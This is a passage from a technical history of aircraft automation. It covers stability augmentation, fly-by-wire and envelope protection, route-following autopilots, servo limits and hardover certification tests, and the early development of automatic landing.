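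Limiting a damper's travel protects against a damper that does the wrong thing, but not against the loss of the damper, and by the 1960s several aircraft became unmanageable without one. McRuer and Johnston's survey includes the B-58 bomber, in which losing the yaw damper made the roll damper or autopilot unstable, and the experimental B-70, which pilots could not manoeuvre in roll at high supersonic speed with the dampers off. The Air Force planned to fit the B-58 with a triplicate yaw damper, and the F-111 had a yaw damper that kept working after a failure. In these designs, the backup for a failed channel (a chain of sensor, computer and actuator) was another channel.

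Service experience gave some support for trusting such equipment. The Air Force fitted nearly 300 B-52 bombers with a stability augmentation system that damped yaw and pitch and reduced structural bending. *B-52 stability augmentation system reliability* reports that the system flew more than 300,000 hours with a reliability comparable to that found in the test programme. This agreement is more useful evidence than the hours alone, because it means that tests before service had estimated the failure rate fairly well.

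### Aircraft that need their computers

A conventional aircraft is stable in pitch because its centre of gravity lies ahead of the point where extra lift acts. If a gust raises the nose, the added lift pushes up behind the centre of gravity and brings the nose down again. However, the tail normally has to push downwards to keep the balance, which adds drag and makes the aircraft slower to pitch. Designers can recover some of that performance by moving the centre of gravity back, an approach called relaxed stability. If they move it behind the point where extra lift acts, the added lift raises the nose further, and the error grows until the pilot or an automatic system moves the tail to correct it.

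Whether a pilot can take over when automatic stabilization fails depends on how fast a disturbance grows. A pilot may manage an aircraft in which disturbances double every few seconds. In the X-29, a 1984 research aircraft with forward-swept wings, they doubled in roughly an eighth of a second. At that rate, a disturbance of a hundredth of a degree grows past 2 degrees within one second, when the pilot has barely begun to react.

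Such an aircraft needs a full-authority system, which small series actuators could not provide. In a fly-by-wire system, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to a computer, which moves the surfaces. NASA flew a modified F-8 fighter this way in 1972, with no mechanical linkage to the surfaces. It had a single digital computer, taken from the Apollo programme, and a simpler three-channel analogue system as a backup. The F-16, which first flew in 1974, was the first production fighter to combine relaxed stability with fly-by-wire. Its system compared signals from four analogue channels so that it could reject a faulty one, and it had no mechanical backup.

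The F-16's first flight was unplanned. During a fast taxi test, the prototype began rocking from wing to wing because its roll control was too sensitive, and the test pilot, Phil Oestricher, judged it safer to take off than to stay on the runway. The electronics were working as designed. Redundancy could not protect against an error in the control law, because four channels with the same badly chosen constant would all have produced the same wrong output.

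In 1975, McRuer and Johnston expected fly-by-wire aircraft to generally keep a backup mode in which the stick commanded the control surfaces directly. Such a backup helps only if a pilot can fly the aircraft without automatic stabilization. The Airbus A320 airliner was designed to meet that condition.

### The A320 and limits on the pilot

The A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. A sidestick replaced the control column. In normal operation, moving it sideways commands a rate of roll, and moving it fore and aft commands a load factor, which is lift as a multiple of weight (1 g in level flight). Computers work out how to move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft inside set limits whatever the pilot commands, which is called envelope protection. They limit bank to 67 degrees, even with the stick held fully to one side, and load factor to 2.5 g with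 the flaps up. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, they keep the wing just short of a stall.

Elmer Sperry's 1914 stabilizer applied the same idea through its airspeed fan, but the pilot could disable the fan with a pin. The A320 has no such control for ordinary use, although a crew can remove the protections by switching off certain computers.

Seven computers run the A320's flight controls. The five that handle pitch and roll are of two types, with different processors and different software, so that one design error should not disable them all. After some combinations of failures the system drops to an "alternate law" with fewer protections, and after others to a "direct law", in which the position of the stick sets the position of the control surfaces. If every computer stops, the pilot still has mechanical control of the rudder and the pitch trim, which are meant to keep the aircraft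 flying while the crew restores a computer. The pilot is therefore one of the last fallbacks, and takes on the hardest flying when the protections have gone and other equipment has failed.

Supporters of hard limits point out that an A320 pilot escaping from rising ground can pull the stick all the way back at once and get close to the most lift the wing can give. In an older airliner, the pilot has to feel for the edge of the stall under stress, and will either stop short of it or go past it. A software limit would also have kept the 707 in the demonstration from banking more steeply than the aircraft and trainee could handle, provided that the designers had set the limit correctly.

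Opponents reply that designers cannot foresee every case in which a pilot needs more. Their usual example is China Airlines Flight 006, a 747 that rolled over above the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the design limit. The aircraft was badly bent, but it landed and everyone survived. At the same speed, a pull-out at the 2.5 g limit would have taken roughly 2.7 times as much height. However, limits on bank and pitch might well have kept the aircraft out of the dive, which weakens the argument.

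A better objection to limiters came from military experience with the F-16. Test pilots found that the aircraft could get past its own angle-of-attack limiter, for example by running out of speed in a steep climb, and then settle into a deep stall in which the computers blocked recovery. The manufacturer added a switch that gave the pilot full movement of the tail, enough to rock the aircraft out of the stall. Limiters also depend on their sensors, and the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX later showed how dangerous an automatic nose-down command could be when it relied on a single faulty sensor.

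On 26 June 1988, within months of the A320's introduction, an Air France crew flew one past an air show at Habsheim, France, at about 30 feet, slowing down with the engines near idle. They applied power too late, and the aircraft sank into trees beyond the runway, killing three of the 136 people on board. The captain maintained that the aircraft had not responded properly to the controls. The investigators blamed the low height, the low speed and the late power. The flight-control protection kept the wing from stalling, but the aircraft had almost no speed left to exchange for height, and the protection could not add any.

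Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777 of 1995. The computers make the controls heavier as the pilot approaches the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them. Accident statistics have not settled whether soft or hard limits are safer, because very few flights come near either kind and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways. A soft limit leaves the final decision to the pilot and depends on the pilot being right, while a hard limit depends on the sensors and the designers' foresight. Airbus partly acknowledged that dependence by designing its protections to drop out when the computers can no longer rely on their data.

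## 1940s to 1980s: from holding an attitude to flying a route

While some engineers were giving automatic systems more control over an aircraft's movements, others were extending that control to its flight path. They mostly kept the existing autopilot and added a slower outer loop that set its targets. The simplest example is altitude hold, which Wiley Post's autopilot lacked. If a pressure sensor shows that the aircraft is 100 feet too low, the outer loop commands a slightly higher pitch angle, and the original inner loop moves the elevator to reach it.

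### From course to aileron

An autopilot that follows a route uses three nested loops to steer. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 400 feet per second (237 knots), parallel to its course but 2,000 feet to the left of it.

1. The course loop multiplies the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the course, by a constant. At 0.003 degrees per foot, it commands a heading 6 degrees to the right of the course.
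2. The heading loop compares that command with the present heading. The error is 6 degrees, and it commands 6 degrees of right bank.
3. The bank loop compares 6 degrees with the present bank, which is zero. With a constant of 0.5, it commands 3 degrees of right aileron.

As the aircraft rolls, the bank error shrinks and the ailerons return towards neutral. The aircraft turns at about half a degree per second, and the bank command shrinks as the nose approaches the new heading. Once on that heading, the aircraft closes on the course at about 40 feet per second. When it is 1,000 feet from the course, the course loop commands only 3 degrees of heading, so the heading loop banks the aircraft gently to the left.

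This works only if each loop is slower than the one inside it. A turn takes time, and if the course loop demands results faster than the aircraft can turn, the aircraft will still be pointing across the course when it gets there. In simplified form, the motion is:

T × cross-track acceleration + cross-track speed + k × cross-track error = 0

T is the lag of everything inside the course loop, and k is the fraction of the error that the loop is set to remove each second. The aircraft joins the course without overshooting only if k × T is no more than 1/4, so the course loop's response time must be at least four times T. In the example, the heading loop has a response time of about 12 seconds and the course loop about 48 seconds. If the designer made k ten times larger, the aircraft would overshoot the course by more than a third of its original error.

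*Some Recent Developments in Radio-Controlled Flight and Landing* (Watts and Setzer, 1950), a report for the US Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), derives the same limit for an autopilot following an ILS glideslope. Assuming a lag of one second, a speed of 200 feet per second and typical autopilot settings, it puts the limit at 3,820 feet from the transmitter. Any closer, the aircraft would overshoot unless the designer reduced the sensitivity to suit the narrowing beam.

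### The C-54 across the Atlantic

The most ambitious early use of such loops was a flight from Stephenville, Newfoundland, to Brize Norton, England, by a C-54, a four-engined US Air Force transport that took off on 21 September 1947. According to *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948), the flight took 12 hours and 5 minutes, and neither pilot nor navigator interfered with the automatic equipment. Time's *No Hands* put the flight at about ten hours. The script of a British newsreel, *Robot Plane Flies Ocean*, claimed only that the pilots never touched the controls "after the take-off".

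This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* reproduces an Air Force magazine's description of the system. The pilot lined the aircraft up on the runway and pressed a button. The controller raised the landing gear at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000, then set the power for the climb. In cruise, it held a magnetic heading until a counter had counted off a set number of miles. It then homed on a radio station, lowered the landing gear and flaps, and circled down at 500 feet per minute to 2,000 feet. From there it followed a glide path to the ground.

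The crew had set the headings, mileages, radio frequencies and landing sequence before the flight. The mileage counters counted distance through the air, so the plan depended on the wind forecast. An unexpected crosswind of 20 knots would push an aircraft 200 nautical miles sideways in ten hours. Radio homing could correct this drift, and newspapers reported that two ships along the route had transmitted beams for that purpose.

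Airlines had little use for the complete system. The C-54 carried 14 people, including two pilots and two navigators, so the system saved no crew. A preset route was also awkward for an airliner, which might have to change course or height when a controller asked. Captain Thomas Wells, who regularly flew the aircraft, admitted that some of its landings were hard and said that the Air Force had chosen the C-54 because its landing gear could withstand them. He described the equipment as "strictly in the Model 'T' stage of development".

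Good weather also limited what the crossing proved. Time described an "unusually fine day" at Brize Norton. When the aircraft left for home in October, the newspaper report *Pilotless Return Flight Across Atlantic* also mentioned good weather prospects. Watts and Setzer warned that in very smooth air and a steady wind even poor equipment can appear to fly excellent approaches. They wanted engineers to feed known disturbances into the system and measure its response.

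### What the airlines bought instead

Airlines adopted a more modest device, the approach coupler, which converted ILS signals into turn and pitch commands for their existing autopilots. Keith's *"Brains for George," Flight Path Control Flies North Star on Blind Approach* describes the version that Trans-Canada Air Lines was introducing in 1949. The pilot flew towards the localizer and turned a switch when the needle began to move, and the coupler steered from then on. Once the aircraft settled on the beam, the coupler's output fell to zero, and the autopilot flew alone until something pushed the aircraft off again. Near the runway, the pilot pressed a button to disengage and landed by hand.

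Trans-Canada's testers had made about 40 approaches by then. Watts and Setzer expected couplers of this kind to work down to 50 or 75 feet, but thought fully automatic landings were still far from practical. They estimated that height would have to be controlled at least ten times better for a touchdown than for a low approach, and the flare needed its own control laws.

Crosswinds were a problem even higher up, because an aircraft has to point slightly into the wind to stay on the centreline. The earliest couplers took the runway heading as their reference and commanded a different heading only when the aircraft was off the centreline. With the constants in the example above, an aircraft that needed to point 6 degrees into the wind would settle 2,000 feet to one side. Designers fixed this by adding an integrator, which slowly accumulates the remaining error and adds a correction until the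 error is gone.

Pitch had the same problem. In the case Watts and Setzer calculated, each degree of error in the reference pitch angle left the aircraft 14 feet off the glide path, at a point where a 53-foot error would move the needle to its limit. In a DC-3, CAA engineers tried using the glideslope signal to set how fast the pitch changed instead of the pitch itself. The aircraft then returned to the path after a brief disturbance when one or two people walked from the back of the cabin to the cockpit.

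Some aircraft had an interlock that prevented an outer loop from engaging unless the inner loop it depended on was running. On the Boeing 707, according to an enthusiast site's page, *Auto Flight*, the pilot could not engage the autopilot's beam-following modes unless the yaw damper was on.

### Stored routes and inertial navigation

In the 1950s, airliners began navigating by VOR, a radio beacon that gives an aircraft its bearing from the station, and by distance-measuring equipment (DME), which gives the range. *Radio Beam Coupler System* (Hecht and Jude, 1956) described a Sperry coupler that let an autopilot follow both VOR and instrument landing system (ILS) signals. But VOR courses run only to or from a station. To fly any other course, an aircraft needed a computer to work out its position from bearing and distance.

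The CAA built one that also stored the route. *CAA Type II Automatic Flight and Navigation Equipment* (John Watt and Setzer, 1954) describes a punched tape nearly 16 feet long that held up to 300 courses. The holes for each course set the radio frequencies, the direction and the waypoint at its end. When the aircraft reached the waypoint, the tape moved on and the autopilot turned onto the next course. Because the course signal was limited, an aircraft far from its course flew towards it at roughly a right angle and turned to join it only when close.

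The engineers already knew that the equipment could fly the wrong leg. A false reading of zero distance would advance the tape too early, so interlocks held the tape in place while the radios were retuning, when the DME lost its signal, or when the computer's errors grew too large. The engineers calculated that bearing and distance errors could put the aircraft as much as 6 miles out of position, although they saw errors of no more than 2 miles in limited flight tests.

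Inertial navigation removed the need for ground stations. Accelerometers on a platform steadied by gyroscopes measure the aircraft's acceleration. A computer adds this up over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. Errors also add up, so a constant velocity error of 1 knot produces a position error of 6 nautical miles after a six-hour ocean crossing. Crews could enter waypoints and have the system calculate the heading, distance and arrival time, according to Sam Miller of Boeing in an article included in Mahr (2009), *Boeing's Flight Deck*. The autopilot still received a steering signal, but the signal was now based on a position that the onboard computer calculated.

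### Thrust, pitch and energy

Steering along a route does not determine speed or altitude. In 1950, according to Watts and Setzer, engineers disagreed about automatic throttles. Some wanted the throttle to hold a constant airspeed or angle to the airflow, some wanted it to respond to the glideslope, and some thought automatic throttles were a useless frill. Trans-Canada's coupler moved the throttles and elevator together.

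The disagreement is easier to follow in terms of energy. An aircraft has energy from its height and from its speed, and engineers can express both in feet:

energy height = height + speed² / 2g

rate of change of energy height = speed × (thrust − drag) / weight

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. With drag unchanged, more thrust adds energy, and the elevator mainly determines whether that energy becomes height or speed. Slowing from 300 to 250 knots by raising the nose gains about 1,200 feet if thrust continues to balance drag. An aircraft that is both low and slow needs more thrust, while one that is low and fast can trade speed for height. A throttle loop that uses only speed and an elevator loop that uses only height can therefore work against each other, especially when the engines are slow to respond.

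Descent is a longer version of the same problem. An airliner at 35,000 feet and 460 knots has an energy height of about 44,400 feet, which should fall to about 900 feet by the time it reaches the runway at 140 knots. If the engines idle and the net drag averages a seventeenth of the weight, it needs about 120 nautical miles to lose the difference. If it starts down 10 miles late, it has about 3,600 feet of excess energy height, which the crew must remove with airbrakes or by flying farther. A tailwind carries the aircraft farther while it loses the same energy, so the descent must begin earlier. *Study of a System for Following a Flight Progress Schedule* (1950) had already treated gravity as extra thrust and airbrakes as negative thrust. On a descent of 1 foot in 10, together they could quadruple the range of thrust available for keeping an aircraft on schedule.

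The fuel crisis of the 1970s made this calculation more valuable. Manufacturers first sold separate computers for performance and navigation. For the 767, Boeing combined them in a single flight management computer. *757/767 Flight Management System* (Peal, 1980) lists automatic flight profiles for the best economy among the system's features. The computer stored data on the aircraft's drag and engines, and about 100 kilobytes on airports, radio aids and routes. It used these data and measurements in flight to predict fuel and time for the whole route and to supply targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

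Miller notes that the first version guided the aircraft only sideways, and that vertical guidance took significant effort. Vertical guidance is harder because the right descent path depends on weight, drag and wind, while the sideways path is a line on a map. In July 1981 an industry task force concluded that two-pilot crews were no less safe than crews with a flight engineer, and Boeing adapted the 767 for two pilots at short notice. The new computer took over some of the cockpit work, but the smaller crew had one fewer person to notice its mistakes.

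### Precise flight to the wrong place

When a servo wrongly moves an aileron, the pilot feels the aircraft roll, but a mistake in an outer loop may produce no unusual movement. In the early couplers, a small zero error in the circuit that converted the radio signal made the aircraft fly steadily to one side of the beam. The pilot's needle could still show this offset, because its signal did not pass through the faulty circuit. If the receiver itself was wrong, the needle would be centred and everything would look normal. The 1950 study of flight schedules drew the same distinction. Good control could almost eliminate the effect of wind, but adjusting the control system could not remove a navigation error.

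Later flight management systems addressed part of this problem. Walter explains in *Flight Management Systems* that the computer compares several position sources and estimates the uncertainty in the aircraft's position. It warns the crew if that uncertainty exceeds the limit for the airspace, typically 12 nautical miles over the ocean, 2 en route and 0.5 on approach. But this check doesn't detect a wrong waypoint, which the aircraft can be heading for even when its computed position is exact.

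In November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight to Antarctica followed the route programmed into its inertial navigation system into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed a waypoint's coordinates the night before without telling the crew, who thought their route ran down a flat stretch of sea ice. The accident investigator mainly blamed the crew for descending without being sure of their position, while a royal commission blamed the airline's change. A second or third navigation computer would not have helped, because it would have used the same coordinates.

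Redundancy was also less urgent because faults in route-following usually left time to act. At 480 knots, an aircraft with a 3-degree heading error takes nearly ten minutes to drift 4 nautical miles off course, half the width of a typical US airway. If the flight management computer fails, the crew can select a heading and altitude directly, and the inner loops keep flying the aircraft. Limits inside the autopilot also contain many bad commands. The CAA's modified coupler, for example, could not command an unsafe pitch angle, whatever signal it received. This helps explain why Boeing could offer the 737-300 and its sister models with either one flight management computer or two, whereas landing in the thickest fog required a fail-operational system.

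Ten minutes is enough time to catch an error only if somebody is checking. In September 1983 the crew of a Korean Air Lines 747 flew for more than five hours without noticing that the autopilot was holding a heading instead of following the inertial route. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Autothrottles work both in cruise and on approach, and near the runway a crew has only seconds to catch an error, as in the 2009 accident near Amsterdam.

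## 1950s to 1968: weak servos and the pilot's power to override

A faulty servo can upset an aircraft in seconds, whereas a crew usually has minutes to notice a wrong waypoint. The worst case is a hardover, in which the servo pushes a control surface as far as it can. An autopilot with a single channel has nothing to compare its output with, so it may not detect the fault. In the 1950s, designers and regulators therefore relied on a servo too weak to do much harm and a pilot who could overpower it or switch it off.

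### Ways to limit a servo

On an aircraft without powered controls, the servo pushes against the air, and the force needed to hold a surface at a given angle rises with the square of the speed. A servo that can hold 8 degrees of elevator at 150 knots can hold only about 2 degrees at 300. Each degree produces four times as much force at the higher speed, so the total force on the tail is about the same. A torque limit therefore reduces the available deflection as speed rises, while a fixed travel limit, like the yaw damper's 5 degrees, allows a larger upset the faster the aircraft flies.

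Powered controls weakened this protection. *Autopilots and Autostabilizers*, a chapter of a Royal Air Force manual amended in 1955, explains that in aircraft with powered controls the servo works against the artificial feel system, which supplies resistance at the pilot's controls. The torque limit therefore adjusts to speed only if the feel system stiffens with speed.

Designers could also limit the servo's speed, which made a hardover develop more slowly, or put a slip clutch between the motor and the control cable. The clutch transmits torque up to a set value and then slides, so the pilot can move the controls while the motor is still pushing the other way. Garmin's *Flight Control* describes a current autopilot that limits motor speed and torque and also uses slip clutches.

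A clutch protects the pilot only if mechanics set it correctly. Flying's *Autopilot Servos*, a collection of service reports, describes a twin-engined Beech Baron whose pitch clutch should have slipped at 13 pounds, give or take 2. It took 45 pounds to slip because someone had overtightened a nut during earlier maintenance. The autopilot could have flown normally for years, since the fault mattered only when a pilot had to overpower the servo. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, recommended in *Automatic Pilot Servos, Servo-Disconnects and Overpower Forces* (2011) that operators check that their maintenance schedules include all the manufacturers' tests.

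### How weak is too weak

Restricting a servo so that it can do little harm also limits how much it can help. In turbulence at high speed, the servo may stall against the air loads before it has moved the elevator far enough to correct for a gust. Near the ground, the air loads are lighter, but each degree of elevator has less effect. The autopilot therefore needs larger and quicker movements, which limits on the servo's travel and speed can prevent.

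The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1956) handled this by setting two limits on the servo's stall force, the force at which its motor stops. Flight tests had to show that the autopilot could still control the aircraft adequately at the lower limit, and that it could not impose dangerous loads on the aircraft or push it dangerously off its path at the upper limit. Airlines then had to keep the stall force between these limits.

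Suppose an autopilot needs 20 pounds of force to cope with rough air, and a hardover becomes dangerous at 35. The manufacturer can set the servo at about 27 pounds, which leaves room for it to drift either way. If rough air on the approach requires 40 pounds, no setting is both strong enough and safe. The manufacturer then has to restrict the autopilot's use, redesign the controls, or find a form of protection that doesn't depend on a weak servo.

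The manual required the autopilot to perform in all appropriate manoeuvres. By 1965 the guidance also covered turbulence. If an autopilot had not been shown to work in it, the flight manual needed a limitation or statement.

### Overriding and disengaging

In 1953, the US rule for airliners, Civil Air Regulation 4b.612, required that the pilot be able to disengage the servos positively and also to overpower them. It also required that a malfunction not create hazardous loads or deviations, assuming that the pilot began to correct it within a "reasonable period of time".

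The 1956 manual limited the force needed to override the autopilot on an aircraft with no quick-disconnect button on the control wheel. The pilot had to be able to overcome the servo and the air loads with at most 50 pounds of force in pitch, 30 in roll and 150 on the rudder pedals. These limits applied up to the highest speed at which the manufacturer wanted approval to use the autopilot.

The next year, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Miscellaneous Amendments Resulting from the 1956 Annual Airworthiness Review* (1957) removed overpowering from the airliner rule. Pilots now had to be able to disengage the autopilot quickly and positively, with a release button on each control wheel. The button went on the side away from the throttles, where the hand that stays on the wheel could reach it. The Board listed the autopilot changes among the "less substantive" amendments.

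The requirement became section 25.1329 of the Federal Aviation Regulations. *Automatic pilot system* (1978), the version in the Code of Federal Regulations, still required only a means of disengagement, but it added that an autopilot coupled to navigation equipment must show the crew its current mode. The position of a selector switch was not enough. The added rule addressed outer-loop mistakes, which a release button cannot prevent.

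Other aircraft had different rules:

| Aircraft | Override by force | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners, 1953 | required | required |
| Airliners, from August 1957 | not required | required, with a button on each wheel |
| Small aeroplanes | enough on its own | enough on its own, with a button on the wheel or stick |
| Large helicopters | required | required |

The small-aeroplane entry follows the FAA's rule as printed in 2010. That rule also forbids designs in which one malfunction can cause a hardover in more than one axis. The helicopter rule dates from 1964. An older version required both protections, and so does the current text, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2026), in the eCFR, an online edition of US regulations.

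A pilot can override the autopilot without diagnosing the fault, even if the release button has failed. But this can be dangerous when the autopilot also controls the trim. If the pilot pulls back against the servo, the autopilot may respond to the load by trimming nose-down, and it trims for longer the harder the pilot pulls.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, retell a pilot's account of this in a Beech Queen Air. When the nose dropped, the pilot and a passenger pulled back on the controls, but the nose-down tendency grew. The pilot then noticed the trim wheel turning. Switching off the autopilot did not correct the trim, so they "unplugged the monster". The FAA now advises pilots to leave an autopilot alone or disengage it, but never to "help" it.

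Disengaging the autopilot has its own risk, because the pilot may suddenly have to take over a load that the servo was holding. The Mark 11 autopilot described in the Royal Air Force manual had an indicator that showed how hard the elevator servo was working, so that the pilot could retrim before disengaging. The autopilot also disengaged itself after some failures that produced a dangerous hardover signal. In an emergency, the pilot could press a release button on the control column to cut the autopilot's electrical supply.

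Each protection therefore works in some cases where the other fails, which is a good argument for requiring both. US airliner rules did not require both again until 2006, when the FAA added override requirements for new designs, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006).

### The hardover tests

The 1956 manual set the "reasonable period of time" at three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on an approach, both counted from the moment that instruments detected the aircraft's response to the fault. The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) kept these times but counted them from a later point, when the pilot recognized the malfunction. The FAA reasoned that an airline pilot has no such instruments and first learns of a fault from a deviation, an odd control movement or a warning.

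In the 1965 tests, engineers fed the autopilot a signal equal to the full effect of any single failure, including a failure of the automatic trim. If one component could upset several axes, they applied all the signals at once. The pilot recognized the fault, waited, and recovered by overpowering the autopilot or pressing the release button. On approaches, the pilot could know the purpose of the flight but not when the fault would occur.

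The wait was three seconds in straight climb, cruise and descent, and one second in turns. On approach, with the pilot flying on instruments, it was also one second down to 80 percent of the decision height (160 feet for a decision height of 200 feet). Below that, the pilot could look outside and recover without waiting.

Neither the fault nor the recovery could take the aircraft beyond its speed limits, cause a dangerous deviation or take the load factor outside 0 to 2 g. The FAA allowed more than 2 g, up to the aircraft's design limit, if earlier analysis had shown that the structure could bear the loads. The US circulars gave no maximum bank angle, but *ACJ 25.1329*, their European counterpart, permits up to 60 degrees en route and 30 degrees on final approach. The FAA also set no maximum height loss. Engineers measured the loss and the manufacturer published it in the flight manual, so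 that crews knew how much height to allow for a failure.

A separate test covered servos that shook the controls instead of driving them to one side. Engineers applied an oscillating signal strong enough to saturate the servo's amplifier and varied the signal's frequency to check that the structure could bear the loads.

The tests left out mechanical failures of the vertical gyroscope, which gives the autopilot its reference for pitch and roll. A false reference had caused Lawrence Sperry's crash in 1916.

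The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968) relaxed the load limits further. A hardover could now also take the load factor below zero, if the manufacturer showed by analysis, and where necessary by flight measurements, that the loads stayed within the structure's limits. This let designers use stronger pitch servos, but approval depended more on the quality of the analysis. The FAA did not cancel the circular until July 2006.

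### How much height a failure costs

Suppose a failure pushes the aircraft down at half a g, an acceleration (a) of about 16 feet per second squared. The pilot acts after t seconds and recovers at the same rate:

height lost before the pilot acts = ½at²

height lost during the recovery = (at)² / 2a = ½at²

total = at²

The total height loss is 16 feet after one second and about 145 feet after three, measured from the path the aircraft would otherwise have followed. On an approach the aircraft is already sinking at about 12 feet per second, and levelling off means stopping that descent too. The last column of the table includes that descent.

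| Seconds before the pilot acts | Extra sink rate, feet per second | Extra height lost, feet | Height needed to level off from an approach, feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 45 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 117 |
| 3 | 48 | 145 | 221 |
| 4 | 64 | 258 | 358 |

Occupants would feel half their normal weight during the push and one and a half times that weight during the recovery, well within the 0 to 2 g limits. Those limits protect the structure, but an aircraft can stay within them and still fly into the ground.

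The stall limits how much pulling harder can help. At a typical approach speed, 1.3 times the stalling speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g. A pilot who pulled to that limit after three seconds would still need about 190 feet.

Slowing the servo helps more. If the downward acceleration builds evenly to half a g over the three seconds, instead of starting there, the extra altitude loss falls from 145 feet to about 42. Many real failures would fall between these two cases, because an aircraft takes time to pitch even when the elevator moves quickly.

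For ILS approaches with a coupler, the FAA used such losses to set the lowest height at which a crew could use the autopilot. Engineers plotted the aircraft's path after the worst failure against a line that started 15 feet above the runway threshold and rose 1 foot in 29. The autopilot's minimum height was where the two just touched. On a 3-degree glide path that crosses the threshold at 50 feet, the line is 86 feet below an aircraft at 200 feet, but only 52 feet below one at 100 feet. A dip of 64 feet, the height lost with a two-second response, would stay above the line at 200 feet but cross it at 100.

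### Whether the pilot notices

All of these figures depend on the pilot paying attention. In 1965 the FAA justified the delays by noting that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times, and that earlier certification programmes had accepted three seconds. Neither point is a measurement of how long pilots take to react.

Beringer and Harris quote a 1983 review by Cooling and Herbers, which found no studies to support either delay. They also repeat a suggestion that the numbers came from 1960s tests of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The numbers cannot have originated there, because both were already in the 1956 manual, but such tests could have supported them later.

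Beringer and Harris ran their own experiment in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engined light aircraft. They told 29 instrument-rated pilots that the study was about routine use of autopilots, then introduced faults 13 to 15 minutes apart. During one fault, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees per second. Half the pilots disconnected it within 8 seconds and 69 percent within 13, but the times ranged from 1.8 seconds to 107. If the roll continued at that rate, it would reach 48 degrees after 8 seconds and 60 after 10.

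These times run from the start of the failure and include noticing and deciding as well as acting, so they do not directly show that three seconds after recognition is too short. Airline crews would probably do better, because these pilots flew alone, without airline training, and in a simulator that did not move, so they could not feel the roll begin. But height loss depends on the total time, and the certification tests fixed only the part after recognition. The time before recognition came from test pilots who knew that faults were likely.

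Slow faults are harder to notice. Beringer and Harris also used a pitch drift of 0.2 degrees per second. On an approach at 140 knots, if the flight path follows the nose, that drift puts the aircraft about 40 feet too low after 10 seconds, while the pitch changes by only 2 degrees. An aircraft at 100 feet when the drift began would have hit the ground by then, since even a normal descent from that height takes about 8 seconds. The FAA later decided that crews needed more help, and announced in *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* that it would evaluate features that provide this help when certifying airliner autopilots.

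Even a pilot who acts within one second of a half-g failure needs about 45 feet to level off, so after a failure at 40 feet the aircraft would hit the runway or the ground short of it. In clear weather, a pilot watching the runway with hands on the controls may react sooner, so the tests allowed no delay at the lowest heights. In fog, the pilot may be unable to see the runway. A weaker servo would make the failure less severe, but an automatic landing also needs a firm, well-timed flare. To land airliners in fog, engineers therefore needed redundant channels that could contain a fault without waiting for the pilot.

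## 1945 to 1975: automatic landing introduced in stages

British engineers spent most of the late 1940s and 1950s getting a single autopilot channel to land an aircraft accurately, because redundant channels were of little use until one channel could do this. Airlines then handed the landing over to the autopilot in stages, starting in good weather.

### Why Britain led

Fog forms easily over northwest Europe on still, cold winter days, and in the 1950s coal smoke made it thicker. The fog could close London's Heathrow airport for days at a time. This hurt British European Airways (BEA) more than most airlines, because Heathrow was its main base and many of its other airports had the same weather. BEA also had several accidents after the war while approaching or landing in poor visibility. It responded by having one pilot fly on instruments while the other looked for the runway and took over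 to land. This made low approaches safer, but the second pilot still needed some view of the ground to land.

The Royal Air Force wanted automatic landing because its V-bombers would have to disperse to airfields around the country in a nuclear alert, whatever the weather. In 1954 it issued a formal requirement for the bombers to land automatically.

The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, which the government had set up in 1945 as part of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, did most of the research. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained its plan. With the radio beams of the time, a skilful pilot could get down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards from touchdown, but could land from there only if the ground was in sight. The unit decided to improve the guidance all the way to the runway and connect it to an autopilot. It chose this over showing the pilot an artificial picture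 of the runway, because wavelengths short enough to produce a sharp picture might not get through fog.

### Making the guidance good enough

Autopilots of the day were built for cruising. The unit began with the Honeywell C-1, the autopilot used in American bombers, which applied at most about one degree of aileron for each degree of bank. This was too weak at approach speed, because control surfaces lose effect as an aircraft slows down. Its replacement, a Smiths Mark IX, moved the controls at a rate proportional to the aircraft's rate of rotation and allowed stronger corrections.

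The Mark IX's level reference tended to drift. The autopilot sensed only rates of rotation, so it had to add them up to calculate bank angle, and small errors accumulated during a turn. Pendulums corrected these errors in straight flight but could not be used directly in a turn. Taylor's colleagues solved this by connecting a sideslip-sensing pendulum to the ailerons during the approach. They had tuned the autopilot to turn without sideslip at approach speed, so any sideslip almost certainly meant that the level reference was wrong.

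They then recorded 100 approaches at Woodbridge in Suffolk. The probable error, the distance from the runway centreline that half the approaches should stay within, was 16 yards. Taylor attributed 11 yards to the radio beam and 12 to the control of the aircraft. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so removing either one would have reduced the total only to 11 or 12 yards.

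If errors of that size had lasted until touchdown and followed the bell curve Taylor assumed, nearly three in ten aircraft would have landed off the side of a 150-foot-wide runway. Even with perfect control, errors in the beam would have put about one in eight off the runway. The autopilot could not fix that, so the unit needed better guidance.

For sideways guidance it laid two magnetic "leader" cables, each about a mile long, one on either side of the runway line. A detector in the aircraft used their field to find the centreline. Unlike a beam from a distant transmitter, the cables were not affected by reflections from buildings. Several RAF airfields had them, but most civil airports lacked the space. By 1958 aircraft had landed automatically with only the localizer for sideways guidance, and better transmitter aerials made the cables obsolete in the early 1960s.

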